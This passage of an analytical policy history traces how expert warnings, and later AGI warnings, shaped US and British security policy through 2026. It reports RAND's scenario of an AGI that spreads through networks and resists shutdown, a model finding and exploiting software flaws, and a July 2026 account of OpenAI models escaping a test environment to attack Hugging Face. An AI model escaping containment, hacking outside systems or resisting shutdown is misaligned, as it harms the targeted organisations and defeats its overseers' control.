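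Clinton was open about the novel's influence, telling an interviewer in 1999 that "sometimes people with an imagination are not wrong" (*Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, 1999). But the policy had started before he could have read it. A Japanese cult, Aum Shinrikyo, attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in March 1995, and Iraq admitted that year to having made biological weapons. Clinton signed a directive on terrorism in June 1995. Congress paid for training in US cities from 1996, and officials were already saying that a biological attack was only a matter of time. Lederberg had been warning of the danger for decades. The novel probably explains why Clinton took a personal interest in 1998, and perhaps how fast he moved, but he was expanding an existing program.

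This case belongs partly with the exaggerated warnings, although the government responded mostly with medicine and training. In the 25 years after the White House meeting, no terrorist killed more than a handful of people with a biological weapon. Anthrax spores mailed to journalists and senators in 2001 killed five people, and the stockpile supplied antibiotics to others who might have been exposed. Officials had been worried about foreign terrorists, but the FBI concluded that the sender was a scientist at the Army's own biodefense laboratory. Lederberg and Meselson, who disagreed about much else, both came to worry that the administration had overstated the danger so badly that it might have done more harm than good.

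### What separates the cases

| Case | Message | Channel | Triggering event | Accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSC-68, 1950 | Soviet danger will peak in 1954, so rearm | Internal paper ordered by Truman | Korean War | Right about local aggression; overstated bombs and probably intentions | Defense spending more than quadrupled |
| Gaither report and missile gap, 1957–61 | US bombers are exposed; Soviet missiles will soon outnumber US ones | Expert committee, intelligence estimates, leaks, an election | Sputnik | Right about bombers, wrong about missile numbers | Safer bombers; large missile build-up |
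| Team B, 1976 | The Soviet Union aims to win a nuclear war | Rival intelligence panel, leaks, pressure group | Soviet build-up; later Afghanistan | Mostly wrong | Higher estimates; support for the build-up of the 1980s |
| Biological weapons, 1969 | These weapons don't help the US and may spread | Scientist with access to Kissinger; formal review | Sheep deaths, Vietnam protests | Largely right about the weapons; the Soviet program grew anyway | US renunciation, then a treaty |
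| *WarGames*, 1983–84 | Outsiders can break into military computers | Film that drew on an expert | Film's release; real break-ins | Right about the weakness, far-fetched about war | Security directive, which Congress later cut back |
| *The Cobra Event*, 1998 | Terrorists may use engineered germs | Novel, then an expert meeting | Earlier attack in Tokyo | Real but overstated | Drug stockpile, training |

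Accuracy alone doesn't explain which warnings led to arms build-ups. The MAUD report was right on its main point and led to a bomb, while the 1998 warnings were overstated and led mostly to vaccines and antibiotics.

The subject of a warning seems to matter more. The accurate warnings mostly concerned things that US officials could check for themselves. Vessey needed a week to find out whether outsiders could get into military computers. The Gaither committee could count bombers and time a takeoff, and Nixon's officials knew what their own biological weapons could do. The inaccurate warnings concerned the plans of a secretive rival or of unknown terrorists, and the United States took four years to get good evidence about the missile gap. Warnings about AGI include both kinds. Officials can test within weeks whether a US model can break into a power grid's software, but a forecast of what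 a Chinese laboratory will have in three years is more like the missile estimates.

The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* argues that the costs of an ambitious US security policy are spread thinly across the public, while the benefits go to organized groups that then have a reason to exaggerate threats. Public debate is therefore poor at correcting exaggeration, and fears tend to outlast the dangers that caused them. This argument fits the missile gap well. It also fits 1984, when the NSA gained powers because of a warning, but that warning was accurate. A warner's interest in the outcome is therefore a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

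Nixon's incentives in 1969 were unusual. He gave up biological weapons that his own secretary of defense hardly valued, he could do so alone, and he kept a nuclear arsenal to deter a biological attack. Szilard failed when he asked the government to hold back the atomic bomb, which it valued highly. A leader who thinks of AGI as a decisive advantage would be in the position of Truman in 1945 rather than Nixon in 1969, so Meselson's success is a poor guide to persuading such a leader to stop.

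### Why these cases give no success rate

The table's six cases are too few to show that expert warnings usually change policy, or that half of them do harm. The cases also aren't independent. Three involve the same adviser, Nitze, and the same rival, and Nitze applied what he had learned from one campaign to the next. Wilson thinks Nitze learned from NSC-68 and the Gaither report to state a threat in the clearest terms.

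The larger problem is selection bias, which arises when the outcomes of cases affect which ones are included in a sample. People remember all six of these warnings because something happened afterward. Six successes would be impressive if the government received ten such warnings in the period, but the success rate would be only 1% if it received 600, and nobody knows which total is closer to the actual one.

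Even Nitze had failures that few people would know about if he hadn't become famous for other things. In November 1952 he and a colleague proposed a warning system and civil defense network for about $250 million a year, but nothing came of it. Acheson kept Nitze's paper on US aims in a world war from reaching the president. Less prominent officials must have written many papers like these. Ware's warnings would also have looked like a failure in 1982.

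The missing cases could make security warnings look either more helpful or more harmful. Historians have little reason to write about an exaggerated warning that officials ignored, because it did no damage. An accurate warning that they ignored gets attention only if the disaster happens and someone finds a record of the warning. If a warning prevents a disaster, it may later look exaggerated because nothing happened. Secrecy hides more cases, and the question of how accurate Soviet missiles had been was settled only decades later, after the Soviet Union fell.

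Even with a complete list, it would be hard to predict which warnings would succeed. A post for PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, points out that Americans have worried a lot about nuclear power and very little about genetically modified food, while the French have done the reverse. To estimate a success rate, a researcher would have to start with the warnings instead of the outcomes, for example by tracking for a decade every warning that reached the National Security Council's staff in a given year.

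## How analysts brought AGI to governments, 2016 to 2025

Nobody kept such a list for AGI, but the main attempts to interest governments in it are recent enough to follow one at a time. At the start, governments had almost no interest. In October 2016 a White House report on the future of AI agreed with industry experts that general AI was at least decades away, and concluded that worries about superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

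The Pentagon heard much the same from JASON, a group of independent scientists who have advised the US government since 1960. In January 2017, JASON reported that AI was advancing fast on particular tasks but that there was no comparable progress in AGI. It said that talk of AI as an existential threat seemed "at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It advised the Pentagon to keep its AGI research modest and put more into AI that assists people.

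This was a fair description of the field at the time, but JASON mistakenly treated AGI as a small research area separate from deep learning, which it could see was moving quickly. Five months later, researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The systems that made officials think about AGI came out of deep learning.

People who did worry about AGI were often reluctant to say so in Washington. Former Pentagon official Mark Beall (2025) recalls in his speech *DoD & AGI Preparedness* that many of them feared a government that understood AGI might speed it up. He calls their silence an unfortunate choice and blames it for how few people in Washington expected AGI soon. He may be giving the silence too much weight, because an official who heard such a warning in 2017 could have cited JASON's report in response.

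### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in the defense act of August 2018. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, chaired the 15-member commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. In its final report of March 2021, which ran to more than 750 pages, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. It wanted the armed forces to be ready to use AI by 2025 and the government to spend far more on research and chipmaking.

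The report said little about AGI. Its case rested on what AI could already do, or soon would, for armies, spies and the economy, and on China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In the terms used earlier, the commission held the tool belief and a mild version of the asset belief. The report therefore affected AGI policy indirectly, by getting officials used to thinking of AI as a contest with China. When they later heard arguments about AGI, they already had China in mind as a rival.

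Congress adopted many of the commission's smaller proposals but not its spending target. In May 2024 the Senate AI Working Group, a bipartisan group of four senators, was still urging Congress to reach the commission's figure of at least $32 billion a year for non-defense AI "as soon as possible" (*Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). The senators went further than the commission on AGI, asking congressional committees to define it, assess how likely it was and how large the risks were, and base policy on the answers. One of the four, South Dakota Republican Mike Rounds, introduced a bill in July 2025 to create a Pentagon steering committee on AGI.

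By then the State Department had also paid $250,000 for a much starker warning, a report that the small firm Gladstone AI published in March 2024. The report, which Beall co-wrote, said that advanced AI could in the worst case threaten humanity with extinction, and it urged Congress to outlaw training models with more than a set amount of computing power. The State Department said the report didn't represent its views, and Congress didn't pass such a limit.

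### "Situational Awareness"

Leopold Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him. In it, he tries to show from trends in computing that the government will take over AGI.

1. GPT-2, from 2019, wrote at roughly the level of a preschooler, and GPT-4, from 2023, at the level of a bright high-school student. Developers had used about 2,000 to 10,000 times more computing power to train GPT-4, and better algorithms were worth another factor of 10 to 100. Aschenbrenner expected a further gain of between 1,000 and 1 million times over the next four years. That could produce an AI able to do any remote worker's job by about 2027.
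2. Developers would put millions of copies of this AI to work on AI research, day and night. They might fit a decade of progress into less than a year and arrive at superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence would speed up every other science, weapons included, so its owner could overpower any other state.
4. A rival could skip all this work by stealing the model's weights, or the main research ideas, which might be worth 10 to 100 times more computing power. AI companies had the security of ordinary startups. Only the government could keep out Chinese spies, and once it understood the stakes it would not leave such a technology to private firms. Aschenbrenner expected a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

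The second step drew the most technical doubt. AI researchers need chips to run experiments, and adding a million researchers wouldn't increase the supply of chips in proportion. Aschenbrenner accepted this but replied that a 100,000-fold increase in research effort only had to make progress ten times faster. He argued that the AI researchers would achieve this by choosing and designing their experiments better. He also conceded that developers might run short of training data, and that the last tenth of a researcher's job might be hard to automate.

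The fourth step differs from the others because it predicts what officials will believe. Even if the first three steps were true, officials could be slow to accept them, or could accept them and choose to control private companies from outside. By December 2026 the US government had not taken over AGI development, though Aschenbrenner's dates had not yet passed.

People well outside AI research read the essays. Ivanka Trump recommended them on social media that September, and Aschenbrenner started an investment fund based on his forecasts. This shows that the essays were visible, which Abelson warned against mistaking for influence. Some of the officials most interested in AGI did not get that interest from the essays. Ben Buchanan, for example, had studied AI and security long before they came out. In March 2025, having just left his post as Biden's AI adviser, he told the journalist Ezra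 Klein that he expected something like AGI within a few years, quite likely while Trump was president.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

Party leaders in Congress appoint the 12 members of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission. The first recommendation in its November 2024 annual report was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. It suggested that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-center companies, and that the Pentagon give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

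Neither measure closely resembles the Manhattan Project. The government would have paid private companies to go faster, without owning the laboratories or putting a general in charge. The recommendation also didn't mention safety. Aschenbrenner had wanted a government project largely so that the United States could guard its secrets and use its lead to solve the problem of control, but the commission's text included neither aim. His essays came out five months earlier and used the same historical comparison, so he may have influenced the commission, but the evidence is weak.

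One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely checked the report and judged its evidence for this claim weak. The commission had shown that China was backing AI in general, with a national plan, substantial funding and clear military interest, but not that the Chinese government was trying to build AGI.

Some better evidence was available to the commission. The founder of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had said in 2024 that AGI was its goal, and in January 2025 DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best US ones. But a company's ambition does not show that a state program exists, since several US companies were pursuing AGI at the time without a government project behind them. The claim about China resembles the missile gap claim in that it concerned a secretive rival's plans and officials could not easily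 check it.

Congress did not create the program. Schmidt, who had done much to present AI as a contest with China, opposed the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he co-wrote in March 2025. The Trump administration still used the comparison. Its November 2025 order setting up the Genesis Mission compared the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, though the mission is about scientific discovery.

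### RAND's five problems

In February 2025 Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND published a paper on what AGI would mean for US security. Mitre had earlier helped the Pentagon set up its Chief Digital and AI Office. In a RAND interview, *Artificial General Intelligence and National Security* (2025), he said that technologists who raised the alarm were "a little out of their depth" on national security, while many security officials didn't know where AI might be going. He and Predd wrote the paper for both groups. They did not forecast when AGI would arrive, and argued only that the consequences would be serious enough to justify preparing.

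The five problems, as Mitre described them to senators that March, are these:

1. **Wonder weapons.** AGI might suddenly give one country a decisive weapon. Mitre's example was a cyberattack so thorough that the victim could not strike back by the same means.
2. **Systemic shifts.** AGI might change the balance of power more gradually, for example by making it easier to find forces than to hide them, or by favoring large numbers of weapons over precise ones. Here the country that adopts AGI best would gain more than the one that invents it.
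3. **Empowered nonexperts.** AGI might coach an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous weapon, such as a computer virus. Knowing how to build a weapon isn't the same as building it, but other technologies are making the building easier too.
4. **Artificial entities.** An AGI might act on its own, spread through computer networks and resist attempts to turn it off.
5. **Instability.** The race for AGI might itself lead to war. A state could attack because it believed a rival was close to a decisive lead, even if the rival was nowhere near one.

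The list is most useful for showing that solving one problem can make another worse. Mitre gave two examples in the interview. A Manhattan Project for AGI makes sense to someone who cares only about keeping the US lead, but it might lead China to race too, which would add to instability. A moratorium addresses the risk of an AGI escaping control, but another country might ignore it and pull ahead. He concluded that a sensible strategy shouldn't "over-optimize" for any one problem.

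That is good advice, but it doesn't explain how to choose between policies. Two officials could accept all five problems and still disagree about a moratorium, because one thinks an uncontrolled AGI is likely and the other thinks a Chinese lead is likely. RAND's paper gave no probabilities that would settle their disagreement. Leaving them out probably made the paper easier for both parties to accept.

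### From a hearing to a law

Rounds is the clearest link between analysis and law in these years. On March 25, 2025, he chaired a Senate Armed Services subcommittee hearing on AI and cyber warfare. According to the official transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence Cyber Capabilities* (2025), only two senators attended, Rounds and the Nevada Democrat Jacky Rosen, and the hearing ended within an hour. Mitre was the only person to bring up AGI. The other witnesses came from Scale AI and Cohere, which sell AI to governments, and they talked mainly about how the Pentagon could buy and use more of it.

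Rounds told Mitre that the United States couldn't slow down or its competitors would pull ahead, and asked how to proceed without ignoring the dangers. Mitre agreed that the country should stay ahead, and recommended that the government track what the technology could do, look for military uses (including routes to a wonder weapon), and plan for emergencies such as a loss of control or a Chinese breakthrough. When Rosen asked about guardrails, Mitre said that officials needed tests to show what models could do, and left it to the government to decide on regulation. He later said that the main thing missing at the Pentagon was an effort to anticipate where AI would be in a few years.

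Nobody at the hearing proposed a committee, but section 1626 of the defense bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved on July 9 would create an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee", according to the law firm Akin's *House/Senate Defense Committees Advance AI Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bills* (2025). Rounds introduced the idea as a separate bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 2604* (2025), on July 31. The defense bill mattered more because Congress passes one every year, though the separate bill is mentioned more often.

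The House had its own version in section 235 of its defense bill. That summer, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House panel on competition with China, also offered an amendment for a Pentagon initiative on advanced AI. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) lists its purposes as harnessing advanced AI, assessing its implications for defense and analyzing China's pursuit of it. Negotiators from the two chambers released a compromise on December 7, and the president signed the act, which includes the committee in section 1535, on December 18.

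The final law kept the membership list, the two co-chairs and the three dates in Rounds's bill. The committee was to exist by April 1, 2026, report by January 31, 2027, and close at the end of 2027. But the law changed most of the committee's duties, as a comparison of the bill with AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) shows.

| | Rounds's bill (July) | Section 1535 (December) |
|---|---|---|
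| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
| Definition of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed people on most cognitive tasks | None |
| First duty | Analyze progress toward AGI | Write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI beyond anything that exists, and for reducing its risks |
| Strategy | For adopting AGI, with ethical and policy guardrails | For "risk-informed" adoption and oversight, with technical guardrails and ways for people to override the AI |
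| Money | Consider purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Estimate broad needs for funds, staff and infrastructure |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least once every three months |

The July bill treated AGI mostly as something for the Pentagon to acquire, and raised ways of financing it. The December text gave more space to the belief that AGI is a hazard. It also removed AGI from the committee's name and dropped the definition, so the members can decide what counts as AGI. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* explained the term to readers with a definition from IBM.

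The law covers some of RAND's five problems better than others. The committee must study how advanced AI would affect military doctrine and commanders (part of the second problem) and how people could override it (part of the fourth). The committee must also prepare defenses against adversaries' use of AGI. But the law doesn't mention the danger that the race itself could start a war, and it doesn't require the emergency planning Mitre had recommended in case the Pentagon or a US company loses control of a system. The requirement to forecast AI progress "across multiple time horizons" matches his testimony most closely, because he had complained that the Pentagon wasn't looking ahead.

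### Who can take credit

RAND easily passes the tests of timing and access, because Mitre publicly raised AGI with the sponsor less than four months before the committee first appeared in a bill. The textual match is weaker, since nothing distinctive in his testimony reappears in the law.

Rival explanations are a bigger problem for RAND's claim. In May 2024, ten months before he heard Mitre, Rounds had put his name to a request for Congress to define AGI and assess its risks. In his opening statement at the hearing, he also cited DeepSeek's new model as a reason for the United States to act soon. He may have invited RAND because he was already interested in AGI.

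Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, also claims some of the credit. It says it "helped shape both House and Senate versions" of the committee and that the final text combines ideas from the two. It describes its role in other parts of the act differently, saying it "directly advocated for" a section on securing AI systems and helped another, on assessing AI models, survive the final negotiations. These distinctions make the claims more believable than a general boast, but ARI doesn't say which words it supplied, and outsiders can't check. If ARI did push for the changes between July and December, it may have had more effect than RAND on what the committee must do.

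There is moderate evidence that RAND's analysis contributed to section 1535, and weak evidence that Congress would not have created such a committee without it. ARI plausibly influenced the text, but the only evidence is the group's own account. The case is still better documented than RAND's part in Biden's 2023 order, because the testimony, the bill and the law are public, while RAND's drafts for the order are not.

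### Whether the committee has met

The deadline for setting up the committee passed on April 1, 2026, but there is no public evidence that it has met, though it may be working in private. If it started late, Basumallik and colleagues note, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due. They also think its busy members may send subordinates, who could write an adequate report but put off the hard disagreements.

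The Pentagon previously let a similar body, its Responsible AI Working Council, go without meetings from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials blamed other priorities, Military Times reports. Staff in four parts of the department told government auditors that more collaboration could have helped with problems they ran into during the gap.

At least one senator has tried to make sure the new committee makes progress. On March 3, 2026, Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth for a staff briefing on it within 60 days. In his letter, which his office reprinted in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he suggested six subjects, nearly all about China. They included how far behind Chinese AI was, whether self-improving AI could give one side a permanent lead, and how the United States would detect a secret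 Chinese project.

In the letter, Banks seems to see AGI as an asset, but the answers to his questions would also be useful to people who see it as a hazard. He asked what Chinese officials think about the risks of superintelligence, which any negotiator would need to know. A government that could find hidden data centers could also check whether a rival was keeping to an agreement.

Outsiders should learn more soon, because the law requires the Pentagon to publish the unclassified part of the report due on January 31, 2027. Others have meanwhile asked for more. In March 2026, With Honor, a group that supports veterans in politics, proposed in its *FY27 NDAA Initial Submissions Senate* (2026) that the Pentagon's AI chief take on threats from AGI. That June, Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina offered an amendment to do this. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to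 Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), the AI chief would run war games on AGI, write emergency plans for threats from it, and set up a team to watch China's progress. At least half of the technical staff would need a graduate degree in AI or equivalent experience.

Harrigan's amendment would also have the Pentagon assess whether to build AGI itself, in a secure project under its own command. This would only be a study, but it concerns the fifth rung of the ladder. The amendment covers both emergency plans and a possible government project, which shows how preparing for AGI can lead to proposals for building it.

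### Britain

Britain put money and staff into the problem much sooner. In April 2023 the technology investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* arguing that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". Less than two weeks later the government announced £100 million for a taskforce on AI models, and in June it chose Hogarth to lead the group. The essay probably helped him get the job, but it came out too close to the funding announcement to have caused it. ChatGPT had been out for five months, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI.

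That November Sunak held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute. It hired researchers from leading AI companies and tested new models for dangerous abilities, using access the companies gave voluntarily. By 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff. This put it on the third rung, which the Pentagon's steering committee had not reached. But it had no legal power to make a company hand over a model or delay a release.

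In February 2025 Britain's new Labour government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, three days after Britain and the United States refused to sign a declaration at an AI summit in Paris. Kyle said the institute would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the decision to drop bias. Others saw the new name as a gesture to the Trump administration, which disliked talk of AI safety.

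The change affected the institute's work on AGI less than its new name suggests. Hogarth said that security had been the institute's focus from the start, and it kept studying how people might lose control of AI. In July 2025 it launched a £15 million alignment research fund. The subjects it dropped were the ones furthest from AGI, so this case gives little support to the fear that a security label would crowd out work on loss of control.

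ControlAI, a nonprofit that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, ran the most systematic British campaign, briefing members of parliament one at a time. Leticia García Martínez, who gave the briefings, reported in May 2025 that she had met more than 70 politicians since late 2024. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. She found that very few were up to date on AI or its risks.

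ControlAI asked them to sign a short statement warning that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security" and calling for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed, including Des Browne, a former defense secretary. This is a lot for a small organization, and anyone can check the count because the signatures are public. But a backbencher risks little by signing, and the signatures don't show what share of parliament would agree, because politicians who accept a meeting about AI risk are more likely to be worried about it already.

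The campaign used security language to argue for restraint, whereas the US commission had used it to argue for a race. British politicians may have found restraint easier to support because the companies it would restrict are mostly American. Even London-based Google DeepMind belongs to a US company.

The campaign had not changed the law by the end of 2025. Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto to regulate the companies developing the most powerful models, but the government had not published a bill to do so. The promise predated ControlAI's briefings, so it would have been hard to tell how much the briefings had contributed to any bill.

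## What changed the US position in 2026

In its first year, the second Trump administration treated worry about AI as an obstacle. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, spoke of a "doomer industrial complex". In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick removed "safety" from the name of the government's AI testing institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Yet by May 2026 the White House was planning to examine new models before release, as the Biden administration had wanted. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the reversal to a single model.

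### Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public because it was so good at breaking into software. Some software flaws let an attacker crash a machine, steal data or take control. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

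In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) put a program and its source code in a sealed environment, asked Mythos in about a paragraph to find a security flaw, and left it to work. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Mythos could also write exploits, the code that uses a flaw to break in. Anthropic's previous best model had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos produced 181 when the researchers repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos for an exploit overnight and had a working one the next morning.

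Anthropic had not trained Mythos specifically to do this. The skill came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, so officials had to expect it from other companies' models too. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable. At first outsiders had to take most of Anthropic's claims on trust, because the company kept more than 99% of the flaws secret until someone could fix them. But contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports, and in 89% of them they gave the flaw exactly the same severity rating as the model had.

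Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos before releasing it, a source told Reuters (*Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say*, 2026). A week before the release, Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned the heads of leading technology companies about AI security, according to a CNBC report cited in Reuters' *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (2026).

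*How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* (Ramkumar, Schwartz and Andrews, 2026) describes what was probably the same call. A White House briefing on the new models had helped to alarm Vance, who worried that attackers could use such models against small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments couldn't defend.

On the day of the release, Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of several of the largest US banks to the Treasury. Banks depend on the software in which Mythos was finding flaws. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model had broken into a browser in a way that let a hostile website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. Regulators class all the summoned banks as important to the stability of the whole financial system. Some of the people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Bessent Urgently Summons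 Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) took Powell's presence as a sign that the real concern was this stability, not the administration's existing quarrel with Anthropic.

The Treasury is also responsible for protecting the financial sector, as the Energy Department is for the power grid, so Bessent didn't need a view on AGI to consider Mythos his responsibility. Security institutions had responded to AIDS and climate change in much the same way.

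On April 17 Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, although the Pentagon was still fighting the company in court. One official complained to Axios that Anthropic was using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government", and said it was succeeding (*Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*). Trump's aides were leading the response. When reporters asked Trump about the meeting, he said "I have no idea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says*, 2026).

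### The order Trump shelved and then signed

By early May the White House was drafting an executive order and had described its early plans to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It had also asked Anthropic not to expand access to Mythos from about 50 organizations to 120. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, compared the coming system to the Food and Drug Administration's drug approvals. Wiles then wrote publicly that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

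Wiles, Bessent and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, all wanted an order, but they didn't work together smoothly. Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent thought Cairncross was moving too slowly to protect banks and infrastructure. Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved. The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep leading model testing, while the intelligence agencies wanted to lead it themselves. An official cited in The Daily Beast's *Rift Emerges Inside White House Over AI Regulation* said Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth thought the draft order didn't go far enough.

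Under the draft order, companies could voluntarily give security agencies their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, but he called off the signing when executives were already traveling to the ceremony. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the reversal to phone calls from Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg objecting to the order. Sacks had left his post as AI adviser in March but still attended briefings on the order, and before the call he had reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it. He argued that voluntary testing would work like a licensing system and slow down releases, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of the US lead over China.

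WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order within two weeks, and that executives at several of the largest AI companies told officials they couldn't put it off forever because models would keep getting more powerful. At a White House meeting on June 1, with Sacks on the phone, Trump decided that enough of the industry would accept a 30-day review. He signed the order the next day without a ceremony.

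The Washington Post had obtained an earlier draft and found the final order otherwise largely the same, according to GigaLaw's *Trump Signs Executive Order Giving Government Preview of AI Models*. Sacks won the companies a shorter review but lost the argument, since a 30-day review could turn into a licensing system as easily as a 90-day one.

### What the order and NSPM-11 require

Under the White House text, a developer may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government jointly choose these companies, such as operators of critical infrastructure, to let them repair their systems early. News reports often say that the government gets the model 30 days before the public does, but the public would presumably get it later than the trusted partners.

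Biden's order covered models based on the computing power used to train them. Trump's is based on what a model can do, which is a better guide to danger, but the only ability that counts is hacking. It would not cover a model that could help someone design a biological virus but was bad at hacking.

Three days later Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum for the military, the intelligence agencies and other security bodies (the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026) gives the text). It replaced a Biden memorandum and, like the June 2 order, does not mention AGI. The table below lists the main requirements of both documents and the belief each one fits best.

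| Document | Requirement | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| June 2 order | The Treasury forms a clearinghouse with industry to find software flaws and distribute repairs | Hazard |
| June 2 order | The NSA sets a secret test of hacking ability and decides which models count as "covered" | Hazard |
| June 2 order | Agencies help local governments and infrastructure operators get AI tools for cyber defense | Tool, hazard |
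| NSPM-11 | Agencies change their purchasing within 120 days so that they can quickly get the best models from several companies | Tool |
| NSPM-11 | Agencies make sure no supplier can switch off or alter an AI system that forces depend on, and drop companies that repeatedly act against the policy | Tool |
| NSPM-11 | Security agencies help willing companies protect their models from theft | Asset, hazard |
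| NSPM-11 | Intelligence agencies give priority to collecting information on foreign AI | Asset |
| NSPM-11 | Agencies give priority to research on making AI reliable, steerable and controllable | Tool, hazard |

NSPM-11 is mostly about adopting AI faster. The rule on suppliers responds to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, and agencies can waive the rule on dropping companies for up to a year at a time. The memorandum also orders a classified annex, a test range for military and intelligence uses of AI, and a reserve of outside experts. The research on control could matter for AGI, because it includes ways to shape a system's internal behavior so that it pursues given objectives. But the stated purpose of the research is to meet "mission requirements", and an agency could do that by making a targeting system more dependable.

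The two documents gave the government several new tasks but no power to stop a release. On June 12, the Commerce Department showed that the government had other ways to do this when it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

### From "hoax" to task force

In July, experimental OpenAI models escaped from a secure test environment, got onto the internet and worked together to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers store code (Outlook India, *'Russia, Russia, Russia' Hoax*). Other companies' AI agents also broke into outside firms. Mythos had shown what a person could do with a model, but in these attacks the models did something their developers had not intended.

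In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI developers privately thought the technology could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On September 12 Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He warned that a group of AI systems like those in the July attack could soon take over large parts of the internet, according to *‘A sick conspiracy’: Trump dismisses AI danger warnings as a hoax* (The Indian Express, 2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk also called for more caution.

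Trump answered on September 14 that AI destroying humanity "is a HOAX", and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever wanted rules that would bankrupt them (quoted in The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*). The day before, he had written that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. House Speaker Mike Johnson interpreted the hoax claim more narrowly, saying the hoax was the idea that everyone would be dead in 10 years (quoted in Truthout's *Describing Himself as a “Hoax Buster,” Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns*). Less than a week later, Trump promised to create an "AI Force".

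On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The signers agreed to four layers of checks:

- internal controls on what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the company's board that receives the results

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". Musk and Zuckerberg, who had lobbied against the May draft, both signed the accord. But it has no penalties and doesn't specify who picks the auditors or what standards they should apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding". Earlier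 that day he had said "I will never stifle the growth" of AI, according to Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026).

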